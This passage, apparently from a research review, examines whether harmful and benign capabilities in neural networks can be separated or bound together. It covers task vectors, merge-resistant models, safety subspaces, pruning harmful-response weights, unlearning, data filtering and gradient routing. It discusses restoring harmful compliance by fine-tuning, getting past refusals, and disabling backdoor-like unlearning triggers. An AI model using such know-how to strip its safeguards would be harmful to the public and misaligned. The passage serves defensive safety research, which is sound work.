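One earlier explanation of task arithmetic was that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the network's output is almost a linear function of the change. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by applying the same task vectors to a linear approximation of each network around its pre-trained weights. When they added all eight vectors to the smallest CLIP model, average accuracy was 71.4% in the real network but only 57.1% in the approximation. The network's non-linear part contributed to the accuracy, so task arithmetic doesn't depend on the network being linear. The error was low in a region around the pre-trained weights and rose when the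 coefficients exceeded 1.

Linearity still helps. When the researchers fine-tuned the linear approximation itself, instead of applying finished vectors to it, the low-error region was larger and accuracy after adding all eight vectors rose to 76.5%. With ImageNet accuracy held to at least 95% of its original level, subtraction reduced accuracy on the task being subtracted to 10.9%, compared with 24.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. However, linearised training produces somewhat weaker specialists and requires more computation. Jin, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only*, avoided much of the extra computation by training only the network's attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the input. In their tests on the same model, accuracy after addition was 78.4%, compared with 76.3% for linearised training and 70.0% for ordinary fine-tuning.

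Disentanglement seems to come from pre-training. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the addition experiment on randomly initialized networks. The smallest averaged 48.5% accuracy when trained on each task separately, but adding the vectors gave 5.5%, about what it scored with no training. They also found that larger models were more disentangled. Both findings are discouraging for a defender, since they suggest that the pre-training and scale that make a model useful also make it easier to add one skill without disturbing another.

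### Interference depends on the update

A linear model with two weights shows how interference arises. Its output is the dot product of its weights and the input's features. Suppose inputs for the first task have features $(1, 0)$ and inputs for the second have features $(0.6, 0.8)$. To raise the output on the first task by 1, a plain gradient method adds $(1, 0)$ to the weights. This also raises the output on the second task by 0.6.

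Adding $(1, -0.75)$ instead raises the first output by the same amount and changes the second by $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$. This update is 1.25 times as long as the first. The two tasks share features, but only the first update makes them interfere.

For features of length 1 with cosine $c$, the shortest update that does the first task fully and leaves the second untouched has length

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - c^2}}$$

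Keeping benign loss constant slows an attacker by this same factor when two gradients conflict. The factor is about 7 when the cosine is 0.99. Interference becomes unavoidable only when the features are exactly parallel.

A real benign task has many inputs with different features, which makes interference harder to avoid. Suppose the output must also stay the same on a third input, with features $(0, 1)$. With only two weights, any update that changes the output on the first task also changes it on at least one of the other two inputs. In general, an update can produce the harmful behavior without changing any benign output unless the harmful features are a weighted sum of the benign ones. A network with billions of weights has far more directions for such an update than this toy model, though preserving a broad range of benign abilities would rule out some of them.

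Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, prove the corresponding statement for networks near their pre-trained weights. The features are replaced there by $J(x)$, the derivative of the output on input $x$ with respect to the weights. To first order, the update for task $j$ leaves task $t$ alone exactly when

$$\tau_j^{\top} J(x) = 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in D_t$$

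Researchers have shown that adding or subtracting a fine-tuning update can change one task without affecting others if each task relies on its own internal features, but they acknowledge that real tasks often share features. To keep the effects separate, researchers must therefore shape the update during training.

### Training updates not to interfere

Liu and colleagues do this with OrthoReg, a penalty that pushes the columns of each layer's weight update to be perpendicular to one another. The penalty uses no information about other tasks, but they argue that the resulting updates will also tend to be perpendicular to the updates for other tasks, and the measured cosines between CLIP task vectors did fall. In the largest CLIP model, accuracy after adding all eight vectors rose from 84.1% to 88.2%. When they combined the penalty with attention-only training, subtraction lowered target accuracy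 to 14.7% instead of 24.9%, with a loss of about one percentage point on ImageNet.

The combined model reached 100.08% of the average accuracy of its own specialists, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a near-total absence of interference. But the reported figures imply that the specialists were weaker, averaging about 88% accuracy with the penalty and about 94% without it. So the method removed nearly all the interference partly by reducing accuracy on each task.

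Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, penalise interference more directly. While training an update $\tau$ for one task, they add a cost proportional to

$$\tau^{\top} G_t\, \tau, \qquad G_t = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_t}\big[J(x)^{\top} J(x)\big]$$

Here $J(x)$ is a matrix with one row for each output. In a linearised network, the penalty is the average squared change that the update causes in the outputs on task $t$. It has the same form as the Hessian estimate of the increase in loss when moving away from a benign minimum, so it steers the update into directions that are flat for the other task. The full matrix $G_t$ is too large to store, so Porrello and colleagues approximate it layer by layer. Training a new task requires only this compact summary of the old task, not its data.

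With this penalty, the largest CLIP model scored 91.6% after addition, close to the 93.8% that separate specialists achieved. Subtraction cut target accuracy from 65.0% to 3.5%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.5% to 72.6%. The penalty also pushed each vector's measured effect on inputs from other tasks toward zero.

The gains were smaller for language. On six text-understanding tasks with T5-base, a small Google language model, adding the updates gave 78.7% with the penalty and 76.9% with linearised training alone. A single model trained on all six tasks together scored 83.6%. So even when two updates don't add well, a network with the same architecture may still be able to learn both skills. Adding them successfully does prove that weights with both skills exist.

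### Do these results apply to dangerous skills?

The definition of weight disentanglement covers only tasks that have no inputs in common, such as recognising cars and recognising handwritten digits. But a question about how a virus enters a cell could come from a vaccine laboratory or a weapons programme, and the correct answer is the same for both. It makes no sense to require that one task's update change that answer and the other's leave it unchanged. Some questions belong only to weapons work, but answering them probably uses many of the same internal features as vaccine work, and this kind of overlap undermines Liu and colleagues' guarantee.

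Toxicity is also a poor stand-in for dangerous knowledge. GPT-2 could already write toxic text, and subtracting the fine-tuning update mainly made it do so less often, which is closer to changing a tendency than to removing a capability.

Another problem, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, is that the 2022 experiments used tasks whose vectors were almost perpendicular to one another. To see what happens with related tasks, they trained an image model to tell odd digits from even ones in several datasets of coloured digits. Colour was linked to the answer in the same way in both datasets of an "aligned" pair, in opposite ways in a "contradictory" pair, and in only one dataset of an "irrelevant" pair. They added the whole of the first task's vector and varied the amount of the second, looking for the amount that best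 kept both skills and the amount that best removed only the second.

| Relation between the tasks | Accuracy when keeping both (first, second) | Accuracy when removing the second (first, second) |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 91.8%, 88.4% | 95.0%, 50.3% |
| Aligned | 95.6%, 92.5% | 95.2%, 90.5% |
| Contradictory | 79.5%, 62.5% | 94.2%, 5.0% |

When the tasks were unrelated, adding and subtracting fine-tuning updates both worked. With aligned tasks, it was easy to have both skills but impossible to remove only one. With contradictory tasks, it was easy to remove one skill but impossible to have both. Li and colleagues proved matching results for a simplified one-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They showed that, in this simplified model, removing one of two aligned tasks gets harder as the tasks become more closely aligned.

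Vaccine biology and weapons biology share facts and methods, so they probably resemble the aligned pair more than the other two. If so, a model could easily have both capabilities, and subtracting the dangerous one would also remove much of the useful one. They would be inseparable in the everyday sense, which is close to the worst case for a defender.

A coupling would have to make such a pair behave like the contradictory one. Even the contradictory pair's inseparability isn't global, because a digit's shape shows whether it is odd or even whatever its colour, so a network that ignored colour could do well on both datasets. The failure probably came from adding two updates that each relied on colour as a shortcut.

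### Models protected against merging

Model merging combines the weights of separately trained models, usually by averaging them or adding task vectors. It lets people copy a specialist model's skills with little compute, but it can also strip out safety training. Several research groups have tried to build models that work normally alone but ruin any merged model that includes them. This is a small-scale test of forced inseparability, because each skill works alone and the defender tries to stop anyone from combining them in one network.

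Wei, Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Disrupting Model Merging*, describe their method, PaRaMS, as the first defence of this kind. It reorders and rescales parts of the network in ways that cancel out, so every output stays the same. Suppose a signal is multiplied by two weights in succession, 2 and 3, for a product of 6. Changing the weights to 20 and 0.3 leaves the product at 6. But averaging the changed weights with the original ones gives 11 and 1.65, whose product is about 18, so the merged model no longer works as before.

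In *Model Unmerging*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) present MergeLock, which applies the same principle to the attention layers, using random matrices and their inverses. They report that including a protected model usually cut a merged model's performance by more than 95%, and that an attempt to realign the weights recovered only about 5% of the original performance. They also report that PaRaMS was much easier to undo, with recovery methods restoring up to 95% of performance in many cases. In *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2025) take a different approach that includes spreading task information across the layers. They report performance losses of up to 90% in merged image and language models, and of less than 1.5% in the protected model itself.

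These protections did well in their developers' tests. In *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*, Guo et al. (2026) agree that methods such as PaRaMS and MergeLock can stop basic merging attempts, but report that these methods share geometric weaknesses.

That finding is consistent with a function-preserving reparameterisation, which changes the coordinates in which the network stores its skills but not the skills themselves or how they depend on one another. The original weights still exist and compute the same function. Even Wang and colleagues claimed only that recovery from MergeLock was infeasible without data or significant computation, which is a claim about an attacker's resources.

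A more recent method builds in the fragility during training instead of disguising a finished update. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRAP², which trains an update to give low loss at full strength and high loss at other strengths. This targets merging because averaging $N$ updates scales each of them by $1/N$. On eight image tasks with ViT-B/32, the smallest CLIP model in the earlier experiments, protected updates averaged 88.1% accuracy when used alone, the same as unprotected ones. TRAP² also works with adapters, small updates that developers publish without the full model. When Jang and colleagues applied MergeLock to adapters alone, the matrices no longer cancelled, and standalone accuracy fell to about 6%.

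TRAP² is closer to the coupling that defenders want, because merging can damage the other skill too. When Jang and colleagues merged a protected traffic-sign adapter with an unprotected car-recognition adapter, accuracy fell on both tasks. But the training objective only penalises changes in the strength of the update, so resistance to merging is no evidence that the protection resists further training with the update kept at full strength.

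## Where trained language models hold harmful and benign abilities

Most tasks in the task-vector experiments, such as recognising cars and reading digits, were easy to tell apart. Other researchers have looked directly for harmful behaviour inside safety-trained language models. Two of their studies seem to contradict each other: one found no directions in the weights that belong to safety alone, while the other found that harmful answers depend on a tiny set of weights that the model's other abilities mostly don't need.

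### Directions that safety shares with everything else

Several proposed defences assume that safety training changes a model along a few special directions. If so, a developer could block later changes along those directions and still let the model learn along others. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

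They started with the difference between a model's weights after safety training, $W_A$, and before it, $W_0$. Singular value decomposition breaks this difference, for each weight matrix, into a sum of simple parts:

$$W_A - W_0 = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each $u_i$ is a direction in the layer's output, and $\sigma_i$ measures how much of the change lies along it. The span of the $k$ directions with the largest $\sigma_i$ is the candidate "safety subspace". If $U_k$ is the matrix with these directions as its columns, multiplying any later update by $P_k = U_k U_k^{\top}$ keeps only the part inside the subspace, and multiplying by $I - P_k$ removes that part.

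The researchers then fine-tuned the safe models separately on mathematics problems, to get a useful update, and on harmful answers, to get a harmful one. The share inside the subspace grew with $k$ at the same rate for both updates and for randomly chosen directions. If the subspace were specific to safety, it should have contained a larger share of the harmful update than of the useful one.

Keeping only the part of the useful update that lay along the top directions improved mathematics more than keeping an equally large part along random directions, and doing the same with the harmful update made the model more harmful. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change along the top directions has a large effect, whatever the training was for. However, the advantage over random directions was sometimes small. With three quarters of the directions kept, the smallest Llama model scored 3.66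 for harmfulness on a five-point scale, compared with about 3.55 for the random controls. In the smallest Qwen model, one of the two random controls did slightly better than the top directions.

Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether harm could be filtered out of a mixed update. They trained models on data that was 20% harmful and 80% mathematics. In the largest Qwen model, this raised mathematics accuracy from 74% to 81% and harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96. Removing the part of the update inside the candidate subspace lowered both usefulness and harmfulness. Compared with removing random directions, it lowered usefulness faster and harmfulness at about the same rate, so the targeted filter was worse than a random one.

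Perhaps safety has its own subspace somewhere else. To look for it, the researchers compared the main directions of different updates with each other. If $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ hold the $k_1$ and $k_2$ main directions of two updates, the overlap is

$$\frac{\|Q_1^{\top} Q_2\|_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. It is 0 when the two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 when one contains the other. A dedicated safety subspace should make the safety update and the harmful update overlap most, since they change the same behaviour in opposite ways. Instead, the harmful update overlapped most with the mathematics update. When the researchers repeated the comparison with models tuned only for safe answers, the strongest overlap was between the safety and mathematics updates.

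The score ignores sign, so an update and its exact reverse have an overlap of 1. A high score can show that two kinds of training use the same directions, which coupling requires, but progress in one could still either help or damage the other.

### Harmful answers depend on few weights

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, removed individual weights instead of directions. They gave each weight $w$ the score

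$$I(w) = w \cdot \frac{\partial L_H}{\partial w}$$

where $L_H$ is the loss on harmful answers. Setting the weight to zero changes this loss by about $-I(w)$. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of $-0.2$ scores $-0.1$, so removing it should raise harmful loss by about 0.1. The most negative scores therefore mark the weights that do most to produce harmful answers. From that list the researchers crossed out every weight that was also important for ordinary instructions, and they set the rest to zero.

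They needed to remove only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, which is 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. They then tried several ways of getting past the models' refusals and scored the answers with StrongREJECT. The unpruned models averaged between 0.15 and 0.43 out of 1 in the three tests below, and pruning reduced the scores by these amounts:

| Test | Llama, 8 billion | Qwen, 14 billion | Qwen, 32 billion |
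|---|---|---|---|
| Translated requests with a role-play instruction | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Very long prompts | 43.8% | 92.6% | 94.7% |
| Further training on harmless data | 88.0% | 59.4% | 31.8% |

Scores on general benchmarks mostly held up. Instruction-following fell most, partly because the pruned models refused some harmless requests, including questions about personal finance. Refusals don't fully explain the drop in harmful answers, because when the researchers also disabled refusals, the pruned models often produced incoherent text instead.

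The pruned models could still recognise a harmful request and explain why it was dangerous, once the researchers had got past the initial refusal. Pruning weights chosen using one kind of harm also reduced other kinds. For example, pruning for malware reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm.

This separation seems to come from safety training. It was much clearer in safety-trained models than in their predecessors, and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, showed no separation beyond refusal. In a series of saved versions of OLMo 3, separation beyond refusal appeared only when the developers began training the model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully distinguish the effect of safety training from that of additional training in general.

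Fine-tuning on harmful examples brought back most of the harmful answers, so most of the knowledge behind them must have survived the pruning. But some answers after fine-tuning had the layout of harmful instructions and contained nothing a reader could act on.

Researchers disagree about where in the network the mechanism behind harmful output sits. In *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, Ganguli and Moraffah (2026) replaced a model's internal signals on harmful prompts with its signals on matched harmless ones. This had the most effect in the later layers, mainly in the MLP blocks, which process each position separately. They describe a sparse set of neurons that act as a gate, but in their tests no small group of neurons had a significant effect by itself. Orgad and colleagues found that refusal depends on a few consecutive layers and that harmful generation is more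 spread out.

### Shared directions without shared weights

The two results are compatible, because two updates can have the same directions without changing any of the same weights. Suppose a layer has four weights. Useful training changes the first column, and harmful training changes the second:

$$\Delta_{\text{useful}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{harmful}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

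Both updates push the layer's output along $(1, 1)$, so their overlap on Ponkshe and colleagues' score is 1. Projecting that direction away erases both updates, but resetting the two weights in the second column undoes only the harmful one. Real updates are far messier, but the example shows why two behaviours may be separable by weight even when they can't be separated by direction.

Some of the separation that Orgad and colleagues found comes from their method, which excludes weights that matter for ordinary tasks before it removes anything. But a control experiment suggests that the method doesn't explain all of it. When they used the same procedure to target the recall of general facts, factual accuracy and harmful answers declined together, roughly in proportion, so the method doesn't separate every ability it targets from the rest.

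Both studies mainly measured willingness to comply with harmful requests. Ponkshe and colleagues scored the harmfulness of answers to requests that a safe model refuses, and Orgad and colleagues state that the weights they removed support producing harmful answers, not the knowledge behind them. This is a problem for a defender who wants to bind willingness to general ability, because safety training itself appears to concentrate harmful compliance in weights that benign tasks barely need. An attacker who only has to restore compliance has little reason to disturb anything else, as OpenAI's test of gpt-oss also suggested.

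Dangerous knowledge may be harder to isolate, as the control experiment on facts suggests. The best evidence comes from attempts to delete it.

### What deleting knowledge costs neighbouring subjects

Unlearning means deliberately removing particular knowledge from a trained model. Researchers usually test it with multiple-choice questions from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The paper also proposed an unlearning method, CUT, and compared it with three others on Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model. The goal was to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity while keeping everything else. The last three columns below show accuracy on ordinary exam questions from MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. Guessing would score about 25% on every test.

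| Method | Hazardous biology | Virology | College biology | All exam subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 52.4% | 65.3% | 58.5% |
| CUT | 29.3% | 22.9% | 64.6% | 57.0% |
| SCRUB | 43.4% | 41.0% | 53.5% | 51.9% |
| SSD | 55.2% | 40.4% | 48.6% | 41.5% |
| LLMU | 59.5% | 40.3% | 54.2% | 45.2% |

CUT removed most of the measured hazardous knowledge and barely affected college biology, so the two were at least partly separable in this model. But ordinary virology, the subject a vaccine laboratory would need most, fell to the level of guessing. The average over all subjects dropped only 1.5 points, so the average alone would have concealed this loss. The other methods removed less of the hazardous knowledge and did more damage to college biology.

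Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured how this damage spreads. They took 584 topics from the hazardous-biology questions, ranked Wikipedia articles by how close they were to each topic, and generated about 353,000 questions from the articles. They then tested 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models modified with eight unlearning methods. For nearly all methods, accuracy fell most near the target and recovered with distance. The recovery was smooth for some, but TAR and GradDiff caused steep losses at every distance.

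Such losses could mean that the subjects rely on the same parts of the model, or that the method is crude. Rinberg and colleagues found that the pattern of damage depended heavily on the method. When they repeated the test on three other base models, the curves were nearly identical across models. This doesn't rule out that the models themselves contribute to the pattern, because the comparison covered only two of the eight methods, and models that learned from similar text may well organise biology in similar ways.

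In the same study, performance dropped much less on differently worded questions about the same hazardous topics than on the original test questions. An evaluator who used only the original questions could therefore conclude that a model had lost its knowledge of a subject when it had mainly stopped answering those questions.

Other results suggest that unlearning often targets a pattern in the text instead of the underlying knowledge. According to *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), making a model forget that Paris is the capital of France also weakens its memory that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly. Many changes to the model can make "Paris" a less likely answer, and some of them damage what it knows about capitals in general. Deleting hazardous facts would probably damage knowledge of harmless biology in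 the same way, according to the paper.

In an example from *RA$^2$* (2026), a model that had undergone unlearning could name chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green. The same model answered with gibberish when the prompt began with a note that the question appeared in a biosecurity review. The model clearly still had the fact, but its ability to use it depended on the surrounding words.

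### Entanglement and the cost of forgetting

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues proposed a way to predict how hard unlearning will be. Their entanglement score uses the model's internal representations of the data to forget and the data to keep. It compares the spread within each group with the distance between the groups, and it is high when the groups overlap. Unlearning was harder when the score was higher, but they варied the score by choosing different data, which might have been harder to unlearn for some other reason.

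Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, kept the data and the unlearning methods fixed and varied the model. They trained six small language models, with 254 million parameters each, on English Wikipedia. They used a procedure that steers biology knowledge into a reserved part of the network for a different share of each model's training steps, from none to all. The more they used it, the further apart the model's representations of biology and other subjects became, on Zhao and colleagues' score and on two other measures.

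They then made every model forget biology with three standard methods, and compared the models at the point where each one's loss on biology had risen by 0.4. Under two of the methods, the most disentangled models had about a quarter as much damage in other subjects as the most entangled model. Under the third, the most entangled model had only 1.3 times as much damage, and the error bars overlapped. Medicine, chemistry and earth science were damaged more than distant subjects, partly because they are closer to biology and partly because the methods did nothing to protect them.

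This is good evidence that entanglement causes some of the damage, though the training procedure may have changed other properties of the models. It also means that the subject matter alone doesn't determine entanglement, since the same articles produced a more or less separable model depending on how the researchers trained it.

How entanglement affects a fact's chance of surviving unlearning depends on the method. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) scored facts about Harry Potter by how strongly they connect to other facts. Before unlearning, models recalled well-connected facts more easily, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. A method that overrides the model's answers weakened this relationship but left it positive. A method that directly raises the loss on the unwanted text reversed it, so the best-connected facts were the least likely to survive. The paper attributes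 this to these facts sharing weights with many others in the set to be forgotten, which means training updates those weights repeatedly.

All these experiments measured the damage caused by removing knowledge, whereas an attacker wants to add it. Deleting weapons biology may damage a model's knowledge of virology, but teaching it weapons biology may not. If the two subjects share facts, teaching one may even help the other, as with the aligned tasks in Li and colleagues' digit experiment. Rinberg and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that a model can rebuild a deleted capability by recombining harmless fragments, and that removing the capability cleanly would require removing those fragments too.

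### Do single neurons mix unrelated concepts?

A defender might hope for a different kind of link, between dangerous knowledge and unrelated abilities. For many years, the leading theory of neural networks suggested that such links were everywhere. A neuron here is a single unit in one of the blocks that transform the signal at each position. When active, it adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the signal passing through the network. Early studies found neurons that responded to seemingly unrelated things, most famously one in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

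The usual explanation was superposition, the overlapping storage of features described earlier. A network with too few neurons would store several unrelated concepts in one neuron, because concepts that seldom occur together seldom interfere. If this were the general rule, one neuron might serve an arbitrary pair of subjects, such as pathogen biology and medieval poetry. Retraining the network to change the first could then disturb the second, although a large network would have many other neurons that could compensate.

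Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), argues that researchers misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped produce some of the original findings, retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, at the same size and on the same data. In the new version's last layer, 99 to 100% of the neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

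Cammarata made preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. About 90% of these halves have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Many neurons that seem to mix concepts began by detecting one concept and later extended to related ones. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one function.

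Other work supports parts of this view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely using its neurons as using features extracted by a second, specially trained network. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that short descriptions can capture what neurons do and predict when they activate.

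Critics think the essay's conclusions go too far. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models for how many neurons each needs to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share needed for each piece of text fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron has a clear meaning, a large model combines a great many of them at every step.

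Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to the output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in Anthropic's fellowship programme. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 was active for questions about two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. It contributed the name "John" in both cases, because the program is called John the Ripper.

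That neuron has a single clear meaning, yet two unrelated subjects depend on it, so removing it could weaken both facts. A neuron that represents how a virus attaches to a cell would also be interpretable, and it would be equally useful for vaccine and weapons research. Capabilities can therefore be hard to separate even when each neuron has one clear meaning, although such neurons make accidental links between unrelated subjects less likely. Cammarata also found that neurons in smaller versions of the image model represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than combinations of unrelated ones. If language models behave the same way, limited capacity would mostly cause related subjects to share neurons, which is the kind of overlap that tends to help an attacker.

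Single facts were spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many of them before a model got a fact wrong, although most of the neurons they changed represented something related to the fact. A method that changes only a few may leave enough of the others for the model to recover the fact.

In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that had undergone unlearning of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Some worked much like a backdoor, a hidden response that particular inputs trigger. Damage to neighbouring subjects may then partly reflect how many inputs set off the trigger, which would fit the chlorophyll example. In that case, the damage would overstate how much knowledge the subjects share. An attacker who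 has the weights would only need to disable the trigger, not reteach the model the subject.

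## Training methods that keep dangerous knowledge apart or leave it out

Unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge that a model already has, and much of that knowledge tends to survive. A developer can instead leave the dangerous material out of the training text, or steer what the model learns from it into weights the developer later deletes. Both approaches also test separability more directly than unlearning does. If two models differ only in whether they learned from dangerous text, and they do equally well at everything else, their other abilities didn't depend on that text.

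### Leaving the text out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison in *Deep Ignorance*, training each 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments).

Their filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which the researchers had extracted from papers related to biological threats. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two such terms and passed. The strict version of the filter discarded all the others. In the gentler version, a small classifier scored the flagged documents, and the researchers put the low-scoring ones back. Even the version that needed more computation used less than 1% as much as training did.

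O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with modified versions of the WMDP biology questions. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that hides the options and checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability. The table shows three of their filtering combinations. Guessing would score about 25% in the first three columns.

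| Filter | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strict throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Strict, then gentler in the last phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Gentler throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did little better than guessing when the options were hidden. Their MMLU scores fell by at most 1.7 points, and two of the three general averages rose. Very little of the general ability measured here therefore depended on the removed text, even though that text included many harmless documents.

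However, the filters had little knowledge to remove. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model only until it reached about 50% on the original hazardous-biology test, and in the table it scores just 18 points above guessing with the answer options shown and 11 with them hidden. The questions test facts, but building a weapon would also take laboratory skill and troubleshooting that no multiple-choice test measures. The results are weak evidence about vaccine work too, because the researchers' separate score for benign biology leaves out virology, which overlaps too much with the hazardous questions.

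Removing whole documents is also crude, since an otherwise harmless document can contain a few sentences about the dangerous subject. OpenAI's GPT-2 learned basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. For any given loss of medical knowledge, their models were better at biology than models trained with whole documents removed.

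The largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, learned as little about medicine as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering. The effect of token filtering grew with model size. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. Medicine and biology are about as close as weapons and vaccine research might be, so this result is encouraging for developers who want to keep capabilities apart. It counts against binding them together, because the model didn't need medical knowledge to be good at biology.

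### Teaching a filtered model what it missed

O'Brien and colleagues then trained their filtered models on the missing biology. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on harmless data didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal signals on harmful subjects.

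Each attack still took little computing time in absolute terms, about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to get than computing time. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to produce, even though they contain only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material.

Filtering doesn't always work. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI found one version ineffective for gpt-oss. They add that developers seldom publish how much they removed, which makes it hard to explain why results differ. Filtering seems to work better at removing knowledge than at removing harmful tendencies. Models trained without toxic text aren't consistently harder to turn toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because scientific knowledge requires precise facts and comes from a small share of documents, while a tendency doesn't require such facts.

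### Dangerous text supplied in the prompt

A model doesn't need to have learned a fact if the user can supply it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. They lacked the facts but could still read and use a technical passage, a general skill that vaccine researchers also need.

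Circuit breaking did interfere with that skill on hazardous subjects, so it complemented filtering. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little in such cases, since a person who can find the text could just read it. That seems right for a model that repeats an answer from one abstract. A stronger model that could combine dozens of papers and explain why an experiment failed would probably add much more, and filtering would do little to prevent that.

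### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Filters miss some documents, and in ordinary training any of those documents can change any weight in the network. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed controlling which weights the data can change instead of filtering the data. Gradient routing multiplies parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the example, so that chosen data change only a chosen region of the network, which the developer can then delete.

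In a 0.7-billion-parameter model, researchers routed learning from 20 tokens, including "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units initially raised the loss on hazardous-biology papers by 1.69 and the loss on ordinary web text even more, by 1.94. The researchers then repaired the model with a little ordinary training and briefly tried to restore its biology knowledge. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 higher on the biology papers and 0.03 higher on ordinary text.

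The biology figure barely changed, to 0.17, when Cloud and colleagues left the 20 tokens out of the calculation. The network had evidently learned related knowledge in the same place, an effect they call absorption. In another model they routed only the word "California" to a single internal dimension, which also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. Their explanation is that once one region has useful features for a subject, the network uses them on unlabelled examples too, so there is less pressure to learn them elsewhere.

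Absorption helps a developer whose labels are incomplete, but it also makes the boundary depend partly on what the network treats as related. A region meant for weapons biology could therefore absorb vaccine biology too.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a successor called selective gradient masking in Anthropic's fellowship programme. They divide the weights into a removable part $\theta_R$ and a part to keep, $\theta_K$, and train differently on three kinds of text:

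- On text labelled as dangerous, the model uses all its weights, but the researchers set the gradient for $\theta_K$ to zero, so only $\theta_R$ changes.
- On text labelled as safe, they switch $\theta_R$ off, so the rest of the network has to learn to manage without it.
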